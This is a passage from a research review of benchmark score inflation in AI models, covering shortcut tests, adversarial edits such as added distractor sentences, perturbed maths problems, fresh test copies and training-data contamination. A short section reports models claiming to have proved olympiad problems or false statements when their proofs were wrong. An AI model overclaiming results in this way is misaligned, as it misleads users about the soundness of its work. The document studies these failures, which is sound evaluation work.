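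Today's large models may also recognise a memorised question from a fragment. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two explanations by deleting words from the questions. They measured the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survived:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With every noun deleted, it still scored about 72.5%, keeping 70% of its above-chance accuracy (R = 70). Across the seven large models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose creators had tried to remove such clues.

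Memorisation did not seem to explain the difference. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could search it for the test's text. With part of the question missing, accuracy fell at least as much on questions whose first sentence appeared in the data as on the others.

They also built new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. The table shows the range of R across models.

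| Words deleted | Questions in MultiNLI's style | Questions without the known clues |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With nouns deleted but words such as "not" and "never" left in place, the models did better on questions that contained MultiNLI's clues than on questions without them. Deleting those small words reversed the advantage. This is good evidence that the models use the clues when a question is damaged, although a single volunteer checked most of the questions and the two sets also differed in length.

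With no words deleted, the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the questions without clues, so they could evidently make the inference when they had the whole question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that MultiNLI can't distinguish a model that follows the clues from one that understands the sentences, because both get high scores.

Namjoo and colleagues note a 2019 warning from Feng and colleagues that partial-input tests can miss artifacts that appear only in the full question. For example, a model might look for words that the two sentences share, and a test that hides either sentence would not reveal this.

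### Is MATH open to the same objection?

MMLU is an obvious candidate for this problem because it is multiple choice. MATH asks for free answers, but the VQA results show that these can sometimes be guessed too. VQA's answers came from a small set, though, and the models that Goyal and colleagues tested chose from the 1,000 or 3,000 most common ones. MATH answers include fractions and algebraic expressions as well as whole numbers, so a guess is much less likely to be right. Someone who knows only that the marble problem asks for a number of pairs might guess a small whole number, but would have no particular reason to choose 7.

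The early results also limit how much simple clues could have raised scores. Even if the best model of early 2021 had earned its whole 6.9% from giveaways, that would be much less than the 37.6 points by which Hypermind contestants missed in 2022. More capable models may find subtler patterns, though. Niven and Kao noticed that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, because it had learned when other clues were better.

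Models could therefore, in principle, guess some MATH answers from part of the question, but such guessing probably doesn't explain most of Minerva's 50.3%. Researchers could check by deleting a number that the solution needs and seeing whether a model still gives the original answer. If it often did, the model would more likely have memorised the answers than found clues in the wording. The check would not detect a model that reads the whole problem, recognises its type and applies a memorised procedure.

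## Altered questions and adversarial examples

Partial-input tests don't detect a model that recognises a type of problem and applies a memorised procedure, because such a model uses the whole question. To detect this shortcut, researchers leave the question complete but change it so that the intended skill still gives the right answer and the suspected shortcut does not. They then compare scores on the original and altered questions. Adversarial examples are inputs altered specifically to make a system fail, like the photographs in adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than Hypermind's contestants expected.

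A lower score on the altered questions may mean that the model relied on the shortcut. But the edits may also have made the questions harder for anyone, or left some with two defensible answers. If people do almost as well on the altered questions as on the originals, neither of these problems can explain a large drop in the model's score.

### Distracting sentences

SQuAD is a reading test of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Its usual measure, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

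In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph in a reading comprehension test. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A strong model that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

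To make these sentences, a program replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question with similar or opposite ones. It then picked a false answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. In the main experiment, Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

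People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but that score took the worst of up to five attempts, so it counted ordinary slips against them. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question. Neither difficulty nor bad editing explains much of the drop, so the models were probably selecting a sentence that resembled the question.

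That habit usually works on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, which rarely contain a decoy. The original scores were therefore accurate for such paragraphs but poor evidence of comprehension. An even harsher attack used a search program to assemble ten-word strings of near-gibberish, which reduced four models' average score to 6.7. This result shows how badly a model can fail when someone looks for its weaknesses, but it does not measure how much SQuAD inflated the model's score.

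Jia and Liang then retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But it had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of each paragraph, where the distraction had been. When they moved the distraction to the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original one.

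### Rules about shared words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied the same approach to natural language inference, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predicted that it did whenever all its words appeared in the first. This rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

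Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. Separate sections of HANS test two narrower versions of the rule. One treats any unbroken string of words from the first sentence as implied by it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply that the actor danced. The other does the same with any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to imply that the artist slept.

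BERT and three older models almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. Where the rule was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT gave the wrong answer every time the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Ninety-five crowd workers scored 76%, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about as well where the rule was right (75%) as where it was wrong (77%), so they weren't following it. Difficulty alone would therefore not explain why the models made most of their errors where the rule was wrong.

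Despite this failure, the rule may have added very little to BERT's score on MultiNLI. In its strict form, the rule applies to about 2,400 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%, and gives the right answer for nearly nine in ten of them. McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. If BERT had depended on the rule for its original score, that score should have fallen. The score of a weaker model that ignores word order did fall, from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT may still have used looser versions of the rule or the giveaway words that Gururangan and colleagues found, but a large failure on altered questions doesn't imply that scores on the original ones were much inflated.

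### Changed numbers and irrelevant kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same arithmetic steps. In a further set, the problems had an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. So did Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

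The table gives scores in per cent for two small open models and three from OpenAI.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain why most models did worse when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models took the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, every model would tend to score lower on the altered ones. A score of 87% on 100 problems also has a margin of error of about 7 points.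 Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison should allow for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops in score would then not be statistically significant.

Chance can't explain the far larger drops caused by irrelevant clauses. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to use every number in a school problem, which is nearly always correct in GSM8K.

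Some of the edits are also open to dispute. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, the difference in price for the whole purchase. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Many people might do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But for the irrelevant clauses, we would need children's scores on the same problems to know how much of the drop is due to weaknesses in the models.

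They also made problems longer by adding two clauses that do affect the answer. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the shorter problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues count such declines as further evidence that models do not reason formally. But longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake, so Gemma's score could have fallen only because the problems were harder.

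### Small edits to MATH

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised procedures for solving problems in MATH, the benchmark that had surprised forecasters most. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems, changing as little of the text as possible. The simple edit changed the answer but kept the method, while the hard edit made the original method fail.

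In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The solver has to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a particular order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must be in the middle, which allows 10 positions, and the other two can sit on either side in 2 ways, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly required all three to sit together but ignored the order and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in three of the other ten.

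| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

The hard edits lowered every model's score, but they were meant to require harder skills as well as different ones. For example, the editors raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers too large for trial and error. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the changes make the problems more complex. Much of the drop could therefore occur even in a model that had memorised nothing.

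Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 20 of each model's wrong answers. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. If the 40% holds for all of o1-mini's mistakes on the hard edits, memorised methods lowered its score by about 8.6 points, roughly half of its 15.8-point drop. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be much smaller or larger.

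Even these errors don't make the original scores false. They suggest a skill that is narrower than it looks.

The simple edits are the better test for false scores because they keep the same solution method and roughly the same difficulty. The clearest sign of memorisation came from MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The edits cut its score from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set, while its score on problems from the test set rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Stronger models lost much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6.1 points over all 279 problems, and o1-mini lost nothing.

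If Minerva had lost 6 points to such edits in June 2022, that loss would explain about 16% of the 37.6 points by which Hypermind's contestants underestimated its score. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems as templates and found that models lost 58% to 80% of their original score, according to Huang and colleagues. A loss on that scale would have cut Minerva's score from 50.3% to between 10% and 21%. The contestants had forecast 12.7%, so it would explain most or all of their error.

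The best model in that experiment was GPT-4. Its close relative GPT-4 Turbo scored 57.0% on Huang and colleagues' original problems and 55.2% after the simple edits, a relative loss of only 3%. Huang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that newer models are more robust. But two models this similar are unlikely to differ so much in what they had memorised, so the two teams probably measured the loss in different ways. Neither result shows how Minerva would have done.

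### Reordered answers on MMLU

The simplest way to alter a multiple-choice test is to shuffle the options. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gupta and colleagues that shuffling can lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%. Shuffling doesn't make a question harder for a person who knows the answer. A model that merely tended to pick, say, the first option would gain from some shuffles and lose from others, so a consistent loss would suggest that the model had memorized the right answer's position in the published test.

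Chinchilla beat the contestants' MMLU forecast by 10.5 points, so a loss of 13% would explain most or all of the forecast error. However, 13% is the worst case, and the effect on a typical model could be far smaller. Chinchilla also predates the experiment by two years.

### Old failures and new models

Samuel Bowman, who helped to create SNLI, objects in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers cite the failures of old models as if new ones shared them. His main example is Jia and Liang's experiment. In 2020 Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, cited it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although the systems in the experiment predated BERT.

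Newer models had already improved on the same altered questions. The best SQuAD model that Jia and Liang tested scored 81 on the original paragraphs and 39 with the most damaging sentence added. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 and 69. When the added sentence was chosen at random, the earlier model lost 31 points and XLNet lost 12, which is still more than the 3.4 points people lost.

Bowman also looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, but readers of this literature end up comparing the newest models' successes with the failures of models about three years older. The difference in performance between older and newer models can be large. On one version of the Winograd test, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%.

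He also warns about tests whose writers keep only the questions a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people sometimes disagree about the right answer and a test-maker could select only those questions. These tests can be useful for finding weaknesses, but their scores don't measure how often a model fails in general.

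Bowman's warning also applies to the mathematics results, because GPT-4o and the o1 models date from 2024 and were several generations old by 2026.

### Whether the gaps shrink

In each mathematics experiment, stronger models lost a smaller share of their score. On the hard edits to MATH, Llama 3.1 8B lost 73% of its original score, GPT-4o 41% and o1-mini 17%. On problems with irrelevant clauses added, Phi-3-mini lost 79%, GPT-4o 34% and o1-preview 19%.

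Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that this is a general pattern. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU. Each question came in 24 versions that should all have the same answer. The versions differed in the wording of the instructions, the number of solved examples, any random text or odd spacing, and a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

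Across all pairs of models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Some of this link is automatic, since a model that is always right is also consistent. But a model with an independent 96% chance of being right each time would get all 24 versions of a question right only 38% of the time (0.96^24). On IMDB, an easy test of whether film reviews are positive, the models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions, so most of their errors were evidently concentrated in a few hard reviews.

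The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's two open models scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made only light changes that preserve the questions' meaning, and they caution that their result may not extend to adversarial attacks.

Consistent answers under light changes also don't rule out a shortcut. A model that follows the shared-words rule in HANS will give the same wrong answer however much random text surrounds the question. Clarke and colleagues found a similar problem in CLADDER, the cause-and-effect test. They removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which a solver needs to work out the answer by causal reasoning. Five frontier models, among the most capable available, lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points, which suggests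 they weren't relying on causal reasoning.

Training a model on the altered questions can also close a gap. This worked for Jia and Liang's model, but it did not make the model robust to a slightly different distraction. New alterations are therefore a better test than old ones, and in 2026 they could still cause large drops. Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, such as Befunge-98, where programs run in several directions across a grid, the best result was 11.2%. Adding three solved examples to the instructions raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

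Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models' programming skill transfers poorly to unfamiliar languages. But these languages are deliberately awkward, and a skilled Python programmer would also struggle with them. Scores from human programmers given the same documentation would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

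## Fresh copies of old tests

An edited question keeps much of the original's wording or structure, so a model that has memorised the original may still benefit. A fresh copy of the test avoids this by replacing all the questions, but it can measure score inflation only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### Two image tests

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set in 1,000 classes, with photographs from the website Flickr. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test photographs for almost a decade. Even if nobody trained a classifier on those photographs, researchers kept the designs that scored best on them, and some of those designs may have done so partly by luck. The published scores would then be too high.

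In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both tests by following the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

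Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test and classifier | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, early neural network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, best classifier | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

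The ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and better classifiers tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old photographs, later classifiers should have improved less on the new photographs than on the old ones. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had already reported the same pattern in a first version of the experiment, with drops of 4 to 10 points.

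Repeated use of the test could still have inflated every score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. But earlier scores would have included the same inflation, so it can't explain why forecasters were surprised.

### Were the new photographs harder?

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. They measured this with selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked a photograph as an example of its class. Their main ImageNet copy had an average selection frequency of 73%, close to the original's 71%, and classifiers scored an average of 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. On a second copy with clearer photographs, averaging 85%, classifiers scored 3.2 points lower. On a third with the clearest photographs, averaging 93%, they scored 2.1 points higher. All three copies came from the same pool of photographs,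 and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from each.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the main copy was harder than the original, although the two had seemed equally difficult. The team included Steinhardt, who later commissioned the Hypermind forecasts. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the ratings were noisy. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the new ones came from a pool in which most were less clear. A new photograph with the same high rating as an original one was therefore more likely to have got it by luck.

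Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the kept coins have the same record as the always-heads coins, but they will land heads less often on the next ten tosses.

They showed each photograph to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so about 70% of the apparent inflation came from the new test being harder.

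### GSM1k

The most careful retest of a language benchmark is GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built it at the data company Scale AI and describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed each problem writer three GSM8K problems that took about the same number of steps to solve and asked for a new one that took as many. In one of the new problems, a street guitarist breaks three strings a week at $3 each, and the solver works out what he spends on strings in a year ($468).

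The writers weren't allowed to use language models. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a general audit. These problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for a model. The team therefore dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

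Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the two sets were alike. Nineteen people who hadn't written any of the problems looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the new problems were harder. Two older language models, which Zhang and colleagues thought could not have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

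The table gives the inflation (S − R, the old score minus the fresh one) for some of the models.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8 | 89.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

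The largest drop was 8 points, and the frontier models' scores barely fell. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems, so they hadn't simply memorised answers.

Individual figures are less exact than they look. Chance gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a model that scores near 50% and 2 points for one that scores near 93%. The figures also depend on the instructions given to the models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the solved examples from GSM8K with others and changed the answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The gap between small and frontier models is therefore more reliable than any one model's figure.

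### Had the models seen GSM8K?

Language models predict the next token, so researchers can calculate how likely a model is to generate a given text. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated this probability for the GSM8K test problems, adjusting for length, and found that models assigning the problems higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k.

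The strength of this link is unclear because the paper reports 0.36 as two different statistics. The abstract gives it as r², which would mean that the probabilities account for 36% of the variation in how models rank by drop. The detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which would mean they account for only 13% (0.36²). Either way, the probabilities leave most of the variation unexplained.

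Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability of generating the test problems. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this second model may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models had a high probability of generating the test problems but almost no drop, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also raise a score without leaked questions by training on very similar problems or releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

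Frontier models may have lost so little because their developers kept test problems out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no sign of inflation, and they doubt that the company would have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If they are right, GSM1k shows that leaked problems didn't raise these models' scores much, but the problems may still have leaked. A model that scores 93% on new problems also has little room for inflation on the old ones.

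### Problems newer than the model

Researchers don't need to write a fresh copy of a test if someone else regularly publishes new problems of the same kind. They can compare a model's scores on problems published after its training ended with its scores on older ones. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this with problems from programming competition websites, and reports signs of contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older set of programming problems. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models, including DeepSeek's, scored lower on LiveCodeBench. New problems may happen to be harder, so a drop in one model's score is better evidence of contamination when other models' scores don't drop.

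MathArena does the same with mathematics competitions, usually testing models within days of each one. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is a number. They used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years. For example, if contestants at a given rank scored 65% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should get about 65% on the 2024 paper.

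Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points, and an early version of the Chinese model QwQ beat the prediction by about 40. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that many models had trained on the 2024 AIME problems, which were widely available online.

An AIME year has only 30 problems, and every model took the same ones. If the 2024 problems happened to suit models better than people, many models would look contaminated at once, though this can't easily explain why QwQ stood out so far from the rest. The 2025 problems weren't all new either. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of them online, but these were mostly easier problems, and they think the overlap had little effect on the results. They also found that the strong results of models trained to reason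 at length largely carried over to new competitions, even though the 2024 AIME scores were too high.

### Right answers and poor proofs

In the USA Mathematical Olympiad, students who qualify through competitions such as AIME write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the 2025 problems to leading models within hours of their release and later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model tried every problem four times. Four former national-level competitors marked the proofs, and each proof was marked independently by two of them.

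Seven of the models scored less than 5%, including OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini, which averaged 1.2 and 0.9 points out of 42. Only one of the seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the olympiad did best, averaging 12.6 points, or 30%.

Models often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or checked a few small cases and claimed the pattern always held. These shortcuts can be enough to get a numerical answer, but they don't prove it. One problem was to find every positive whole number k that makes an expression a whole number. QwQ worked out that all even numbers do, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this mistake on training that rewards models for a single final answer.

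These results are weak evidence for or against score inflation, because the olympiad isn't a fresh copy of AIME. Its problems are harder and its format is different, so a model could do badly on it even if its AIME score were accurate. But the results are good evidence that AIME measures a narrow set of skills. A high AIME score in early 2025 didn't mean that a model could write a sound proof, though some readers may have assumed it did.

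The weakness didn't last. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from the 2026 olympiad. Three models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, but OpenAI published that model's documentation a month after the competition, so the problems may have been in its training data. On AIME and HMMT, GPT-5.5 reached 97%, which leaves almost no room to tell the best models apart.

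In 2025, the models also almost always claimed to have solved the olympiad problems, even when their proofs were wrong, and such false claims have been slower to disappear. The MathArena team now tests for this by altering results from recent research papers so that they are false and asking models to prove them. A model passes if it rejects the statement or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%.

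### A rebuilt MMLU

Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft Research built MMLU-CF to replace MMLU. They had noticed that some models, given only an MMLU question, reproduced its four answer options exactly. For the new test, they collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains and filtered them. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 of the finished questions and kept another 10,000 private as the main test.

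| Model | MMLU (%) | MMLU-CF (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 52.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 58.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2 | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3 | 63.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 70.4 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |

These differences are larger than any on GSM1k, but inflated MMLU scores aren't the only cause, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the new test harder. They had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9. Nearly a third of the MMLU questions were rated below 4, so they chose new questions with ratings centred on 6. The "None of the other choices" option adds difficulty because a solver can no longer assume that one of the other answers is right. They report no human scores that would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

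The difference in how far models' scores fell is more informative. Qwen2 72B lost 7 points more than Gemma 2 27B, a difference far too large to be chance with 10,000 questions. Contamination could explain this, but so could a difference in how well the two models handle harder questions.

Progress on the two tests was similar. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 16.6 points on MMLU and by 15.2 on MMLU-CF, so over 90% of the improvement carried over to the new questions. Comparing scores on MMLU-CF's public and private halves can also help detect future leaks early. In 2024, each model's scores on the two halves were within about a point of each other. If a model later does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions.

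### What share of the forecast misses?

Nobody has published a fresh-copy score for Minerva or Chinchilla, the models behind the 2022 surprises, so their inflation has to be estimated from other models. GSM1k is the best guide for MATH. Frontier models lost almost nothing on it, but Minerva scored only 50.3% on MATH, which left more room for inflation than a score near the ceiling. Eight models that scored between 47% and 60% on GSM8K are a closer comparison, and they lost between 0.8 and 6.3 points on GSM1k. A loss of that size would explain between 2% and 17% of the 37.6 points by which Hypermind's contestants underestimated the MATH score. The largest drop in the study, 8.0 points, would explain 21%.

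The AIME results allow for more inflation. If Minerva's MATH score had been 10 to 20 points too high, inflation would explain 27% to 53% of the miss. But the models tested on AIME came out at least two years after Minerva, when developers had a strong reason to train on competition problems, and the estimate is based on 30 problems a year. Inflation probably explains less than a quarter of the MATH miss, and even less of the following year's. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, 48.6 points above the contestants' forecast, and 8 points of inflation would explain only 16% of that gap.

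Inflation could explain much more of the MMLU misses. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, 23 points above the forecast. GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, scored 16.1 points lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. That drop would explain 70% of the miss if the two tests were equally hard, but MMLU-CF is harder, so the true share should be lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped by 13.2 points. If that whole drop came from difficulty, inflation would account for only the remaining 2.9 points of GPT-4 Turbo's drop, or 13% of the miss. The 13% figure is too low if GPT-3.5 Turbo had also trained on MMLU questions.

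MMLU-CF sets no useful limit for Chinchilla. Llama 2 70B, which had a similar MMLU score, scored 16.7 points lower on MMLU-CF. That drop is larger than the entire 10.5-point miss, and nobody knows how much of the drop came from harder questions.

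## Test questions and near-copies in training data

Newly written copies of a test can show that a model does better on the original, but not how the original questions reached the model. Researchers have searched training data for test questions to find out. They have also deliberately trained models on leaked questions to measure the effect.

### How test questions get in

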